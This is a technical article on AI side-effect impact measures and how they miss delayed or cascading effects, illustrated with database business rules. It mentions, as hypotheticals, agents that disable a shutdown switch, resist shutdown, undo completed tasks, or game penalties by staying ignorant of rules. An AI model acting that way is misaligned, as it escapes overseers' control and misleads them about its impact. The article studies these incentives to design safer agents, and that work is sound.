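# Cascading effects of an agent's actions and what impact measures miss

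## How a small action sets off a chain of effects

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting on its surroundings, for example by moving a robot arm, editing a file, or changing a record in a company's database. The surroundings often react. A changed record can trigger an automatic rule that changes a second record, which triggers another rule. This is a cascade, and the agent that started it may never receive any sign that it happened.

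Some AI safety researchers try to keep agents from disturbing things needlessly by using impact measures. An impact measure is a number for how much an agent has changed the world, and the designer usually subtracts it from the agent's reward. A measure that counts only what the agent changed directly will miss nearly all of a cascade. A measure that compares the future after an action with the future without it can capture much more, but it requires a way to predict both futures.

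### Agents, rewards and side effects

The theory of impact measures comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the field's standard vocabulary. Time is divided into steps, and at each step the environment is in some state, a full description of everything in it. The agent receives the state, picks an action and collects a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing at its task. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now. The agent can also take a do-nothing action (called "noop" in the literature), which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Most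 impact measures use this action as a baseline for comparison.

A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require. In the usual example, an agent has to get from one point to another as fast as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward does not mention the vase, so the agent walks through it. Krakovna and colleagues set beside this an agent that has to make an omelette. It breaks eggs, which is just as irreversible, but nobody can make an omelette otherwise. A flat ban on irreversible actions would save the vase and forbid the omelette. They subtract a penalty instead, so that at each step the agent receives

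$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $d$ measures how far the resulting state $s_{t+1}$ is from a baseline $s'_{t+1}$, such as the state had the agent done nothing. The factor $\beta$ sets the weight of this difference. Walking around the vase takes a little longer, but the delay reduces the agent's total reward by less than the penalty for breaking the vase would. The reward for making the omelette is larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs.

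A vase in the agent's path is the easy case, because the agent breaks it directly and immediately. Krakovna and colleagues also consider an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is whole when the agent lets go, but a few steps later it reaches the end of the belt and breaks. The agent's immediate footprint, meaning the changes its own action makes directly, is the vase's new position. The breakage is a downstream effect, meaning one that the agent's action causes but another system, rule or person (here the belt) carries out. A cascade is a chain of downstream effects in which each change triggers the next.

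### Events and the components that react to them

In most programs, one piece of code calls another, waits for the result and then continues. Hohpe (2006), in *Programming Without a Call Stack*, lists the assumptions behind this approach, including that the caller knows what should happen next and which component can do it. Software built with an event-driven architecture makes neither assumption. A component publishes an event, a notice that something has happened, and each component that has subscribed to that kind of event reacts in its own way.

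In Hohpe's example, a company receives an order and its order-entry system publishes a "new order" event. The financial system reacts by checking the customer's credit or charging a card, and publishes an event when the payment has gone through. The warehouse reacts to the same order by setting stock aside, and publishes an event too. The shipping system waits for both events, then prepares the goods. The warehouse may also find that stock is running low and publish another event, to which the purchasing system responds. One order has led to a parcel and perhaps to a delivery from a supplier, although the order-entry system did not request or wait for either.

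Microsoft's guidance for software designers also says that the component that produces an event has no information about which consumers are listening. It lists the ease of adding new consumers as a benefit. This also makes consequences harder to foresee, because a new consumer can lengthen the chain that an action sets off, even when the component that publishes the event hasn't changed. In *Event Collaboration*, the software writer Fowler concludes that raising an event is a poor way to give a command, because whoever gives a command has to know that something will act on it.

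Chains also form inside a single database. A trigger is a function that the database runs automatically whenever a given kind of change occurs in a table. If the function makes changes too, these may fire further triggers. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, sets no direct limit on the number of levels, according to *Overview of Trigger Behavior* in its manual. However, each trigger belongs to the same transaction as the statement that fired it, so an error in either cancels both.

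ServiceNow, whose platform other companies use to run IT support and track equipment, has a similar device called a business rule. The company defines it as a script that runs on the server when someone displays, inserts, updates or deletes a record, or queries a table. The rule runs whether the change comes from a person filling in a form or from another program. It can alter a task's subtasks when the task changes, or block the change. By default, it also bypasses the platform's access controls, so a small, permitted edit can lead to changes in records that the same user has no right to edit. Rules can also set off further steps. For example, one of ServiceNow's published sample scripts responds to a new comment on an incident (a support ticket) by adding an event to a queue, where something else can react to it.

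Some effects in the chain happen later. ServiceNow's *Scripts and engines execution order* describes asynchronous business rules, which the platform schedules as jobs and runs in the background after the user submits the form. HTTP, the protocol programs use to call one another over the web, also allows for delayed work. Its reply code *202 Accepted* belongs to the group that signals success, but it means only that the server has taken the request. The caller gets this code within moments, though the work may wait for a batch that runs once a day. The server may still reject the request then, and HTTP has no way to send a second code correcting the first.

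### One assignment and what followed

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment for language-model agents, built on ServiceNow's platform. It has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are longer automatic procedures that can span several tables and systems. The paper illustrates the problem with a small case in which a company assigns equipment to its staff. Each asset requires a certain clearance level, and company policy forbids transferring an asset to a user whose clearance is too low. User X has clearance 4 and holds assets A, B and C. An agent must assign two more, D and E, which both require clearance 4.

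Two workflows are active in the background. The clearance rule runs whenever an asset assignment changes, and it lowers the user's clearance by one if they now have more than three assets. The removal rule runs whenever a user's clearance changes, and it removes every asset that requires more clearance than the user now has.

The agent assigns D. This is User X's fourth asset, so the clearance rule lowers User X from 4 to 3. The drop starts the removal rule. C and D both require clearance 4, and User X loses both. The removal is itself a change of assignment and starts the clearance rule again, but User X now has only two assets and the chain stops. (On the same rules, a user left with four or more assets would have lost another level.)

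| | At the start | After the agent's write | After the clearance rule | After the removal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User X holds D | no | yes | yes | no |
| User X's clearance | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| User X holds C | yes | yes | yes | no |
| User X holds A and B | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The agent wrote one field, the holder of D. The database went through four changes: D was assigned, the clearance was lowered, C was removed, and D was removed. Comparing User X's record at the start and end shows two differences, the clearance and C, and the agent wrote neither field. The agent's one write doesn't show up in the comparison because the removal rule reversed it.

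The agent has received only a message that the assignment succeeded, and it goes on to assign E. It still takes User X's clearance to be 4, which would make the assignment obey the policy, but the clearance is now 3. Neither workflow corrects the mistake. One starts only when a user holds more than three assets, and with E, User X holds exactly three. The other, the removal rule, starts only when a user's clearance changes, and assigning E does not change it. E therefore stays with a user who should not have it. Gupta and colleagues found that leading language models seldom completed tasks of this kind without breaking a constraint when such messages were all they had to go on.

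### Four ways past a footprint measure

A measure of the agent's immediate footprint can miss an effect in four ways. This grouping is ad hoc and does not come from any of the works named so far.

An action may cause losses elsewhere in the state. The agent wrote to the record of asset D, but the losses were to User X's clearance and asset C. In real systems, effects spread much further. Gupta and colleagues print part of the audit log for a single update operation. The log, which records every database field that changed, has 88 entries in four tables. The researchers also leave the platform's bookkeeping tables out of their logs because some actions cause hundreds of changes there.

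The removal may happen later. If the removal rule ran as a nightly job, someone who checked the database a minute after the agent's write would find User X one clearance level lower but still holding all four assets.

Other actors, including people, may carry out later steps in the chain. A workflow issued the command to remove C, so the removal does not appear in a list of the agent's own commands. Suppose C was a laptop and User X calls the help desk to ask where it went. If a technician orders a replacement, the purchase is recorded under the technician's name.

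An effect may also arise only from several actions combined. User X could receive three assets without losing anything, but the fourth lowered User X's clearance by one level and removed an asset that User X already had. Similarly, assigning E would have been within policy at clearance 4, and it breached the policy only because the agent had assigned D first. An inspector who checks each write separately against User X's starting clearance will pass both assignments.

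An impact measure can miss the same effect for more than one of these reasons. For example, when a nightly job removes C, the change happens elsewhere in the state, happens later, and is made by something other than the agent.

### Counting writes and comparing futures

A measure that counts only the agent's own writes gives the assignment of D a score of 1, the same score it would give in a database with no rules. Counting all the changes in the audit log, including automatic ones, would also include the clearance and the loss of C. But somebody would have to decide how far into the log to count and which entries the agent caused, since other people and programs are changing the same tables in the meantime.

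Comparing futures instead tests whether something would have been different without the action. If the agent had done nothing, User X would have clearance 4 and assets A, B and C. After the assignment, User X has clearance 3 and assets A and B. The lost clearance level and the lost asset both count as effects of the action, wherever they are in the database and whatever carried out the change.

The comparison has to extend far enough into the future, though. Krakovna and colleagues show that an impact measure misses delayed effects when it compares only one step ahead and its baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Just after the agent puts the vase on the belt, the vase is intact in both the actual state and the baseline. By the time it breaks, the agent has taken other actions, and the baseline starts with the vase already on the belt.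 The vase therefore breaks in the baseline too, and the measure detects no difference. It would miss the effects of a nightly removal rule for the same reason. Their remedy is to simulate forward from both states, assuming the agent does nothing further, and compare the two simulations, which they call inaction rollouts. When the agent puts the vase on the belt, the vase breaks only in the rollout from the actual state. Relative reachability, an impact measure that averages how much harder it has become to reach each state, can use such rollouts, so impact measures do not all ignore delayed effects.

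Combined actions remain a problem even with rollouts. When the agent assigns E, the futures with and without the assignment differ in only one field, the holder of E. An impact measure is based on the size of a change, so the penalty is small even though this assignment is the step that breaches the policy.

Much also depends on the simulation. In a toy world, the program that runs the world can run it twice. To simulate a company's software, however, someone has to know its rules, and in a rollout that leaves out the removal rule, C will stay safely with User X in both futures. Hohpe recommends recording the messages that pass between the components of a running system and drawing them as a graph to show how the components are connected. Such a graph would help, but it contains only connections that have already carried a message. If nobody in the company has yet held four assets, the link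 from the clearance rule to the removal rule would be missing.

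## How relative reachability counts delayed effects

The simplest penalty for irreversible change depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, which makes it nearly useless against cascades. Krakovna and colleagues note that the penalty is as high for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because the first breakage already makes the baseline unreachable. In *AI Safety*, a blog post about the work, Krakovna (2018) calls this a "what the hell effect", in which an agent that has taken one irreversible action has no incentive to avoid the next.

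Relative reachability is an impact measure that first appeared in June 2018 and was revised in 2019. The revision matters for delayed effects because it added a new baseline and the inaction rollouts that go with it.

### Counting the states an action cuts off

The measure starts from reachability, a number between 0 and 1 for how easily the agent can get from a state $\tilde s$ to another state $s$:

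$$R(\tilde s; s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(\tilde s; s)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and $N_\pi(\tilde s; s)$ is the number of steps that policy needs to get from $\tilde s$ to $s$. The maximum means the agent takes the best route available, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. The discount $\gamma_r$ makes distant states count as less reachable. At 0.99, a state five steps away has a reachability of about 0.95, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. Setting $\gamma_r$ to 1 ignores travel time and gives undiscounted reachability, the highest probability of the agent ever reaching $s$.

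Relative reachability then goes through every state $s$ in the set $S$ of all states, and averages how much reachability the agent has lost compared with the baseline $s'_t$:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

This is the $d$ that the designer multiplies by $\beta$ and subtracts from the task reward. (The 2018 version left out the division by $|S|$. That changes which $\beta$ is suitable, but it doesn't change how one action compares with another.)

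Krakovna and colleagues consider a world that contains only two vases. It has four states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. From the first state the agent can reach all four. Once it has broken a vase it can reach only two, so with undiscounted reachability the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks the other vase too, it can reach only the state it is in, and the penalty relative to the intact world rises by another 0.25, to 0.75.

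The formula takes the maximum with zero separately for each state, so a gain for one state can't cancel a loss for another. Empowerment, an older measure of an agent's control over its future, does let gains offset losses. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that destroys a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. The agent's empowerment could stay the same, since it has lost one set of states and gained another, but relative reachability still counts the lost states.

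The formula also has no term for the number of things that have changed. For example, User X lost a clearance level and asset C when the agent assigned asset D. If the agent can reassign equipment but can't raise anybody's clearance, every state in which User X has clearance 4 is out of reach, and the penalty includes that loss. If the agent could also raise clearances, it could put everything back, and with undiscounted reachability the penalty would be zero, however many records the rules had altered. With $\gamma_r$ below 1, there would be a small penalty because the repair takes extra steps. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a detour that turns a two-step route into a five-step one lowers a state's reachability by only about 0.03.

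### Three baselines

The same formula gives very different penalties depending on the state $s'_t$ that it uses for comparison.

The starting state baseline is the state in which the agent began. It needs no simulation, but it penalizes the agent for changes that other people and processes cause. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, a person in a restaurant is about to eat the sushi on a conveyor belt. Once the sushi is gone, the states that contain it are unreachable, so the agent has a reason to interfere by taking the dish away. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines this incentive formally: an agent has an incentive to interfere if, when the task reward is zero everywhere and only the side-effect term remains, some policy scores better than the default course of action, such as doing nothing.

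The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalized for it. This baseline causes a problem when the agent's task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase is moving towards the end of the belt and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the inaction baseline, the vase breaks. An agent penalized for every difference from the baseline will take the vase off, collect the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt so that it breaks after all. Undoing a completed task in this way is a form of offsetting.

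Whether relative reachability leads to offsetting depends on $\gamma_r$. In the undiscounted form, the agent that rescued the vase could still break it, so it has lost access to no states and receives no penalty. In the discounted form, the agent is penalized because the broken-vase states are now a few steps further away. The penalty is small at each step, but over a long episode the total can outweigh the effort of putting the vase back. In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues suggest fixing this in the task reward instead. If the agent earns reward in every state where the vase is intact, rather than once for lifting it, then it loses more reward by putting the vase back than it avoids in penalties.

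*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to avoid both problems. This baseline leaves out only the agent's latest action. It includes earlier actions, so the agent has nothing to gain from reversing them, and doing nothing always receives zero penalty. The 2019 revision of relative reachability adopted this baseline.

However, it can miss delayed effects, such as when the agent moves a vase from a table to the belt at step 1 and the vase falls off the end two steps later.

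| Step | Actual state | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vase on the belt | vase on the table | vase on the table |
| 2 | vase on the belt | vase on the table | vase on the belt |
| 3 | vase broken | vase on the table | vase broken |

With the inaction baseline, the agent is penalized from step 3, when the vase breaks. So the first version of relative reachability could already count a delayed effect, as long as it occurred while the agent was still running and collecting reward. With the stepwise baseline, the two states differ only at step 1, when the agent could still lift the vase off again. No state has become unreachable by then, so the undiscounted penalty is zero throughout.

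The one-step comparison therefore misses an effect only while the agent could still prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper illustrates such a missed effect with a vase dropped from a high-rise, but that example is doubtful under the definition of reachability. If nobody can catch the vase, the states in which it stands safely upstairs become unreachable as soon as the agent lets go, so even a one-step comparison will register the loss. The conveyor belt is the better example, and is also closer to the nightly job that removes User X's laptop, because somebody could cancel that job until it runs.

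### Inaction rollouts

Inaction rollouts repair this by comparing simulated futures instead of single states. Krakovna and colleagues replace the reachability of each state $s$ with its average along the simulated future, which they call the rollout value:

$$RV_s(\tilde s_t) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, R(\tilde s_{t+k}; s)$$

In this formula, $\tilde s_{t+k}$ is the state that follows from $\tilde s_t$ after $k$ steps of inaction. The discount $\gamma$ gives less weight to losses further in the future, whereas $\gamma_r$ lowers the reachability of states that take longer to reach. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. The penalty is the same sum over states as before, with $RV_s$ in place of $R$.

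For the vase on the belt, take $\gamma = 0.99$ and undiscounted reachability, and consider any state with the vase intact. In the rollout from the baseline, the vase stays on its table and that state remains reachable forever, which gives a rollout value of 1. In the rollout from the actual state, it is reachable only at the first two steps, which gives $0.01 + 0.0099$, or about 0.02. The difference is 0.98, so the agent receives nearly the full penalty for a broken vase when it puts the vase down, two steps before anything breaks. The penalty also includes later effects that the simulator predicts. If the falling vase trips a switch that floods the room, the flood occurs only in the rollout from the actual state.

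Rolling out inaction means assuming that the agent does nothing more after each action, which suits some tasks badly. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout it can't prepare its landing, so the penalty for jumping includes a fall that the agent intends to avoid. The paper argues for rollouts that follow some other policy, such as the agent's current one. That would be fairer to an agent that intends to clean up after itself. But the penalty would then be accurate only if the agent carried on, and something may interrupt it halfway through a task such as a database migration. With either kind of rollout, the stepwise baseline penalizes the agent only once, when it sets the effect in motion, so the agent has no incentive to undo the effect afterwards.

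### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the measure that Turner and colleagues proposed with the stepwise baseline, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a list of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued goal $i$ as well as possible. The penalty is the total change in these values compared with the do-nothing action $\varnothing$:

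$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

The agent receives its task reward minus $\lambda$ times this penalty, after dividing the penalty by a scale such as $\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$. The penalty is meant to protect against mistakes in the reward function, which designers often have to correct later. If the agent has kept its ability to pursue many different goals, it has probably also kept its ability to pursue the right one. Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated goals served this purpose in their small test worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP with a method for adjusting $\lambda$ while the agent runs.

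The two measures belong to one family. As Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, set out in their review, both are value-difference measures of the form

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

where $V_x$ is how well the agent can do at goal $x$ from a given state, $w_x$ is the weight of that goal, and $f$ turns a difference into a penalty. Relative reachability has one goal for each state, namely to get there, with a weight of $1/|S|$ each, and its $f$ keeps only decreases. AUP uses the designer's list of goals, and its $f$ is the absolute value, so gains cost as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose the absolute value with shutdown in mind. If doing nothing would lead to the designers switching the agent off, then dodging the switch increases what the agent can achieve, and a penalty on decreases alone would let that pass.

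Their shutdown example also shows how much a one-step comparison can underestimate a delayed effect. The designers will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which gives a reward of 1 per step. Disabling the switch at the first step gets a penalty of only 1, because an agent that did nothing now could still disable it at the next step. If the comparison were with being switched off, the penalty would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the discount of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used in their experiments.

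They also used rollouts, but differently. Their planning agents simulated taking the action and then doing nothing until time step 9, simulated the baseline up to the same step, and compared the auxiliary values there. An effect that has arrived by step 9 and persists counts in full, however late it arrived. An effect due at step 12 counts for little if the agent could still avert it at step 9, and damage that has come and gone by step 9 counts only through the goals it has permanently spoiled. Naiff and Goel note that, in general, the window has to be long enough for delayed effects to show. The rollout value of Krakovna and colleagues has no such cut-off. It averages over all later steps and gives later ones less weight, so an effect counts for gradually less the later it arrives.

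### The price of a late cascade

Relative reachability includes cascades when it uses rollouts and an accurate simulator. The papers don't calculate how heavily it penalizes cascades, but we can work it out from the formulas with a little arithmetic.

Suppose that an action sets off a chain which makes a group of states permanently unreachable $K$ steps later. Until then the agent could still reach them, and without the action they would have stayed reachable forever. Reachability is undiscounted. For each of these states, the two rollouts agree for the first $K$ terms and differ by 1 in every term after that, so the difference in rollout value is

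$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=K}^{\infty}\gamma^k = \gamma^K$$

The delay therefore multiplies the penalty by $\gamma^K$. With a discount factor of 0.99, 98% of the penalty remains after 2 steps, 37% after 100, and 0.004% after 1,000. The penalty after 1,000 steps is too small to change the agent's behavior at any plausible $\beta$.

| Discount $\gamma$ | Delay of 2 steps | Delay of 100 steps | Delay of 1,000 steps |
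|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

$K$ is the time until the loss becomes inevitable, which may come well before anyone notices the damage. An email with confidential data can't be recalled once it is sent, even if the recipient opens it a month later. A cascade that passes its point of no return early is therefore penalized almost in full. Discounting mainly lowers the penalty for slow chains that somebody could still stop, which is partly reasonable because somebody may do so. But the formula doesn't estimate how likely that is, so it applies the same discount factor to a nightly job that a dozen people monitor and to one that nobody knows about.

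The length of a step matters as much as the discount. Suppose an agent acts once per second and the removal job runs ten hours later, 36,000 steps away. Even a discount of 0.9999 per step leaves only about 3% of the penalty. If each step is an hour instead, the delay is ten steps, and a discount of 0.99 per step leaves about 90%.

A designer worried about slow cascades could set $\gamma$ very close to 1, but the simulator's predictions about the distant future would then count nearly as much as those about the next few steps, even though they are usually much less reliable. Naiff and Goel point out that almost any action changes the distant future enormously. Lifting a finger may alter the weather, which delays a conception by seconds, and a different person is born. They conclude that a measure should count only the impact that the agent can predict. A discount does this crudely, because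 it reduces the penalty for all late effects, including perfectly predictable ones such as those of a nightly job.

### The price of a large cascade

The second calculation concerns size. It extends the example with two vases to any number of objects, and again the result follows from the formula without appearing in the papers. Assume $n$ objects, each either intact or broken for good. The agent could break any one of them without touching the others, reachability is undiscounted, and nothing else about the world matters. There are $2^n$ states, and from the baseline, with everything intact, the agent can reach all of them. After a cascade has broken $m$ objects, it can reach only the states in which those $m$ are broken, which is $2^{n-m}$ of them. The penalty is the share it has lost:

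$$d = 1 - 2^{-m}$$

| Objects broken | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.969 | 0.999 |

The penalty for a cascade that breaks ten objects is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues required the penalty to grow with every further irreversible effect, and it does, but the tenth object adds only 0.001. If an agent gains enough from its task to accept a penalty of 0.5, the cascade's penalty will seldom deter it. The later objects add so little because the average gives every state the same weight. With ten objects, only one of the 1,024 states has everything intact, and nearly all the others have two or more broken objects. Breaking the first object makes half the states unreachable, and each further breakage removes half of those that remain.

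The stepwise baseline doesn't change the total penalty. If the agent breaks the ten objects one at a time, the penalty is 0.5 for the first, 0.25 for the second and so on, which adds up to 0.999. An agent that starts in a place where much is already broken will therefore receive only a small penalty for further damage.

Delay further reduces the penalty for a large cascade. Suppose the ten objects break one after another, the first after 100 steps and the last after 1,000, and the agent could save each of them until the moment it breaks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the $i$-th breakage adds $2^{-i}\,\gamma^{100i}$ to the penalty, for a total of about 0.22. The penalty for breaking a single object immediately would be more than twice as large.

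Changing the state weights can remove the compression. Krakovna and colleagues propose weighting states unequally, since people value access to some states far more than to others, and they suggest learning the weights from human feedback. For the ten broken objects, one choice of weights makes the penalty exactly proportional to the damage. It gives equal weight to each state in which a single object is intact and the rest are broken, and no weight to any other state. There are $n$ such states, and each broken object makes one of them unreachable, so the penalty becomes $m/n$. With twenty objects in the world, the penalty is 0.05 for breaking one and 0.5 for breaking ten. AUP's penalty is proportional in the same way if its list contains one goal for each object, such as keeping that object intact, and all these goals give equal reward.

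Weights like these look odd, and choosing them requires the designer to know in advance which objects could break. Krakovna and colleagues devised relative reachability so that designers would not have to list every possible disruption. Uniform weights need no such list, but they are also the reason the tenth broken object adds almost nothing to the penalty.

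## Conditions under which impact penalties misjudge a cascade

The formulas for relative reachability and AUP rely on an accurate simulator and a harmless way of doing nothing. An agent working in a company's software may have neither. Much of the criticism on these and several other points comes from the researchers who proposed the measures.

### Rules missing from the model

In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of what happens when the agent does nothing. Outside a test world, the agent has only its own imperfect model, and Naiff and Goel point out that it uses this model to calculate both the baseline and the deviation from it. If the model is missing a business rule, the effects of that rule therefore add nothing to the penalty.

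A model may also predict that nothing will happen where it lacks data. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the agents learned the effects of doing nothing from experience. If an agent hadn't yet tried doing nothing in a state, the algorithm assumed that the state would stay the same.

Such a penalty rewards ignorance. Suppose two agents make the same assignment, but only one has read the company's business rules. That agent is penalized for the loss of C, and the other isn't. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent could gain by altering its own model until it predicts little impact. Here, an agent could gain simply by not reading the rules.

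Some work from 2025 and 2026 penalizes uncertainty instead. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) computes an AUP-style penalty by averaging the absolute changes in the auxiliary goals' expected values, given the agent's beliefs about the state. With a single goal, an agent that sees a 10% chance of a rule that would bring a penalty of 1 gets a penalty of 0.1, which may be enough to make checking worthwhile. But opposite possibilities cancel, so an action that is equally likely to raise or lower the goal's value by 1 gets no penalty.

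Taking the worst case across models avoids the cancelling. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that insures an agent's actions one at a time and charges for the risk added by each action with outside effects. The premium for a new, irreversible power is the highest such charge under any model in a set of plausible ones, so the removal rule affects the premium as long as one model in the set contains it.

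*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) builds the set of transition probabilities compatible with logged data for each state and action, then computes the risk under the worst of them. With high probability, the result is an upper limit on the true risk, whatever program controls the agent.

The log has to record whatever the rules depend on. The paper allows hidden context to shift the transition probabilities by up to $\eta$ (the sum of the absolute differences), which can add $\eta/2$ to the limit at every step. With $\eta = 0.02$ and 50 steps, that comes to 0.5. If the log leaves out how many assets a user holds, the same assignment will sometimes trigger the clearance rule and sometimes not. Then $\eta$ is 2, its maximum, and the limit is useless. Someone who doesn't know about the rule also can't know which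 $\eta$ to choose. These methods therefore help mainly with gaps the designer suspects.

### Lost options and harm

Relative reachability measures which states the agent can still bring about, which is only loosely related to harm. An agent that wrongly takes away User X's laptop can assign it again, so the penalty is close to zero even if User X can't work for a week. The penalty can also be too large. If all states have equal weight, permanently deleting an obsolete log file can be penalized as heavily as permanently deleting the only copy of the company's accounts.

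When a cascade releases information, a reachability penalty depends on what the designer has included in the state. Suppose an agent moves a confidential file into a folder, and an automatic rule publishes everything in that folder. The agent can take the page down again. If the state describes only the company's files, the agent can still return to every earlier state, so the penalty is nearly zero. But if the state also describes what outsiders know, then once an outsider has read the file, the agent can never return to a state in which no outsider has read it.

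*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, gives an example in which size is the wrong thing to measure. An AI system runs a chemical plant and earns reward for production, minus a penalty for the mass of waste compared with an idle plant. If one reaction releases a little toxic waste and another releases a larger mass of harmless oxygen, the toxic reaction incurs the smaller penalty. A very high weight on the penalty makes the system shut the plant down, and no lower weight makes the harmless reaction score higher than the toxic one.

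The options being measured are also the agent's own. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about AUP and contrasts it with harm to the people affected. This matters for cascades because an agent with administrator rights can reverse nearly everything, so nearly everything it does incurs little penalty, even though User X, who has no such rights, can't get the laptop back. Naiff and Goel describe the general problem that an agent with enough power can have large effects on the world and still keep its ability to reach its goals.

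The usual reply is to build values into the measure, through weights on the states or through AUP's list of goals. Lindner and colleagues accept that this is possible but object that somebody then has to specify values for the whole state space, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary. Naiff and Goel have a better proposal for cascades. They suggest learning from people what counts as a large effect, and they expect more agreement about that than about what is good. Their example is that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a large event. A learned measure can also err on the side of caution, with some loss of usefulness. Help desk staff could probably agree that losing a laptop is a bigger event than losing a log file without agreeing on a theory of value.

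### The open door

In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent has to go to a store and opens the front door to leave the house. Unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

With the stepwise inaction baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because in the rollout it does nothing more, the door stays open and the vase breaks. Closing the door afterwards doesn't remove this penalty, and leaving it open adds no further penalty, because the baseline of doing nothing now also leads to a broken vase. Closing the door takes an extra step, so the agent leaves it open.

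AUP should do worse here, since it penalizes gains as well as losses. Closing the open door improves the prospects of any goal that involves the vase, compared with doing nothing, so AUP penalizes the agent a second time. The table lists the total penalties implied by the definitions if the loss of the vase counts as 1, ignoring discounting and the agent's own position.

| Method | Door left open | Door closed |
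|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts | 1 | 1 |
| AUP, stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts | 1 | 2 |
| Comparison with never having acted | 1 | 0 |

An agent that could stop its own cascade is in the same position. If it has assigned asset D and the removal rule runs at night, it has already been penalized for the loss of C, so it gains nothing by cancelling the job.

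Closing the door is a desirable form of offsetting. Putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt is also offsetting, but it defeats the purpose of the task. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two by the agent's objective, so that the agent should undo effects that were only a means to its goal but preserve those that were the goal itself. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting.

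### Future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' own remedy is the future tasks approach. It starts from the reason why side effects matter, which is that somebody may want the agent to do something else later in the same environment. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for how well it could carry out an unknown next task:

$$\text{extra reward} = \beta D \sum_i p_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(n_i,\, n'_i)}\big]$$

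Here $p_i$ is the probability of task $i$, $n_i$ is the number of steps needed to reach its goal from the actual state, and $n'_i$ is the number needed from the inaction baseline. The paper treats every state as an equally likely goal. $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that.

The maximum delays the reward until both the agent and an imaginary second agent, which starts from the baseline state, have reached the goal. If a task is impossible from the baseline, its term is zero whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to save a dish of sushi that a customer would have eaten anyway. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment no policy collects more of this extra reward than the baseline policy does.

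In such an environment, the approach creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so it inherits the equal weights and the focus on the agent's own options. The important change for the open door is that the baseline again runs from the beginning. The vase is intact in that baseline, and the agent can keep the extra reward by closing the door.

The approach is weaker on cascades that arrive after the agent has finished. It uses no inaction rollouts, and the imagined next task begins as soon as the current one ends. If the removal job is still pending then, the state in which User X holds C is still reachable, so the agent loses nothing. The advice to prefer this baseline for delayed effects therefore holds for a long-running agent, but not for one that makes an assignment and stops a second later.

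It also brings back undesirable offsetting, which Krakovna and colleagues would prevent by rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of those states. Many tasks also have no distinct completed state, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist shutdown.

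One proposal is to use a causal graph instead, letting the agent offset anything except the states that the goal directly causes. This works for the vase and the door, but it fails for User X because the goal is the assignment of D, which directly causes the lower clearance. The agent would therefore not be allowed to offset the damage.

### Letting the rollout follow the agent's plan

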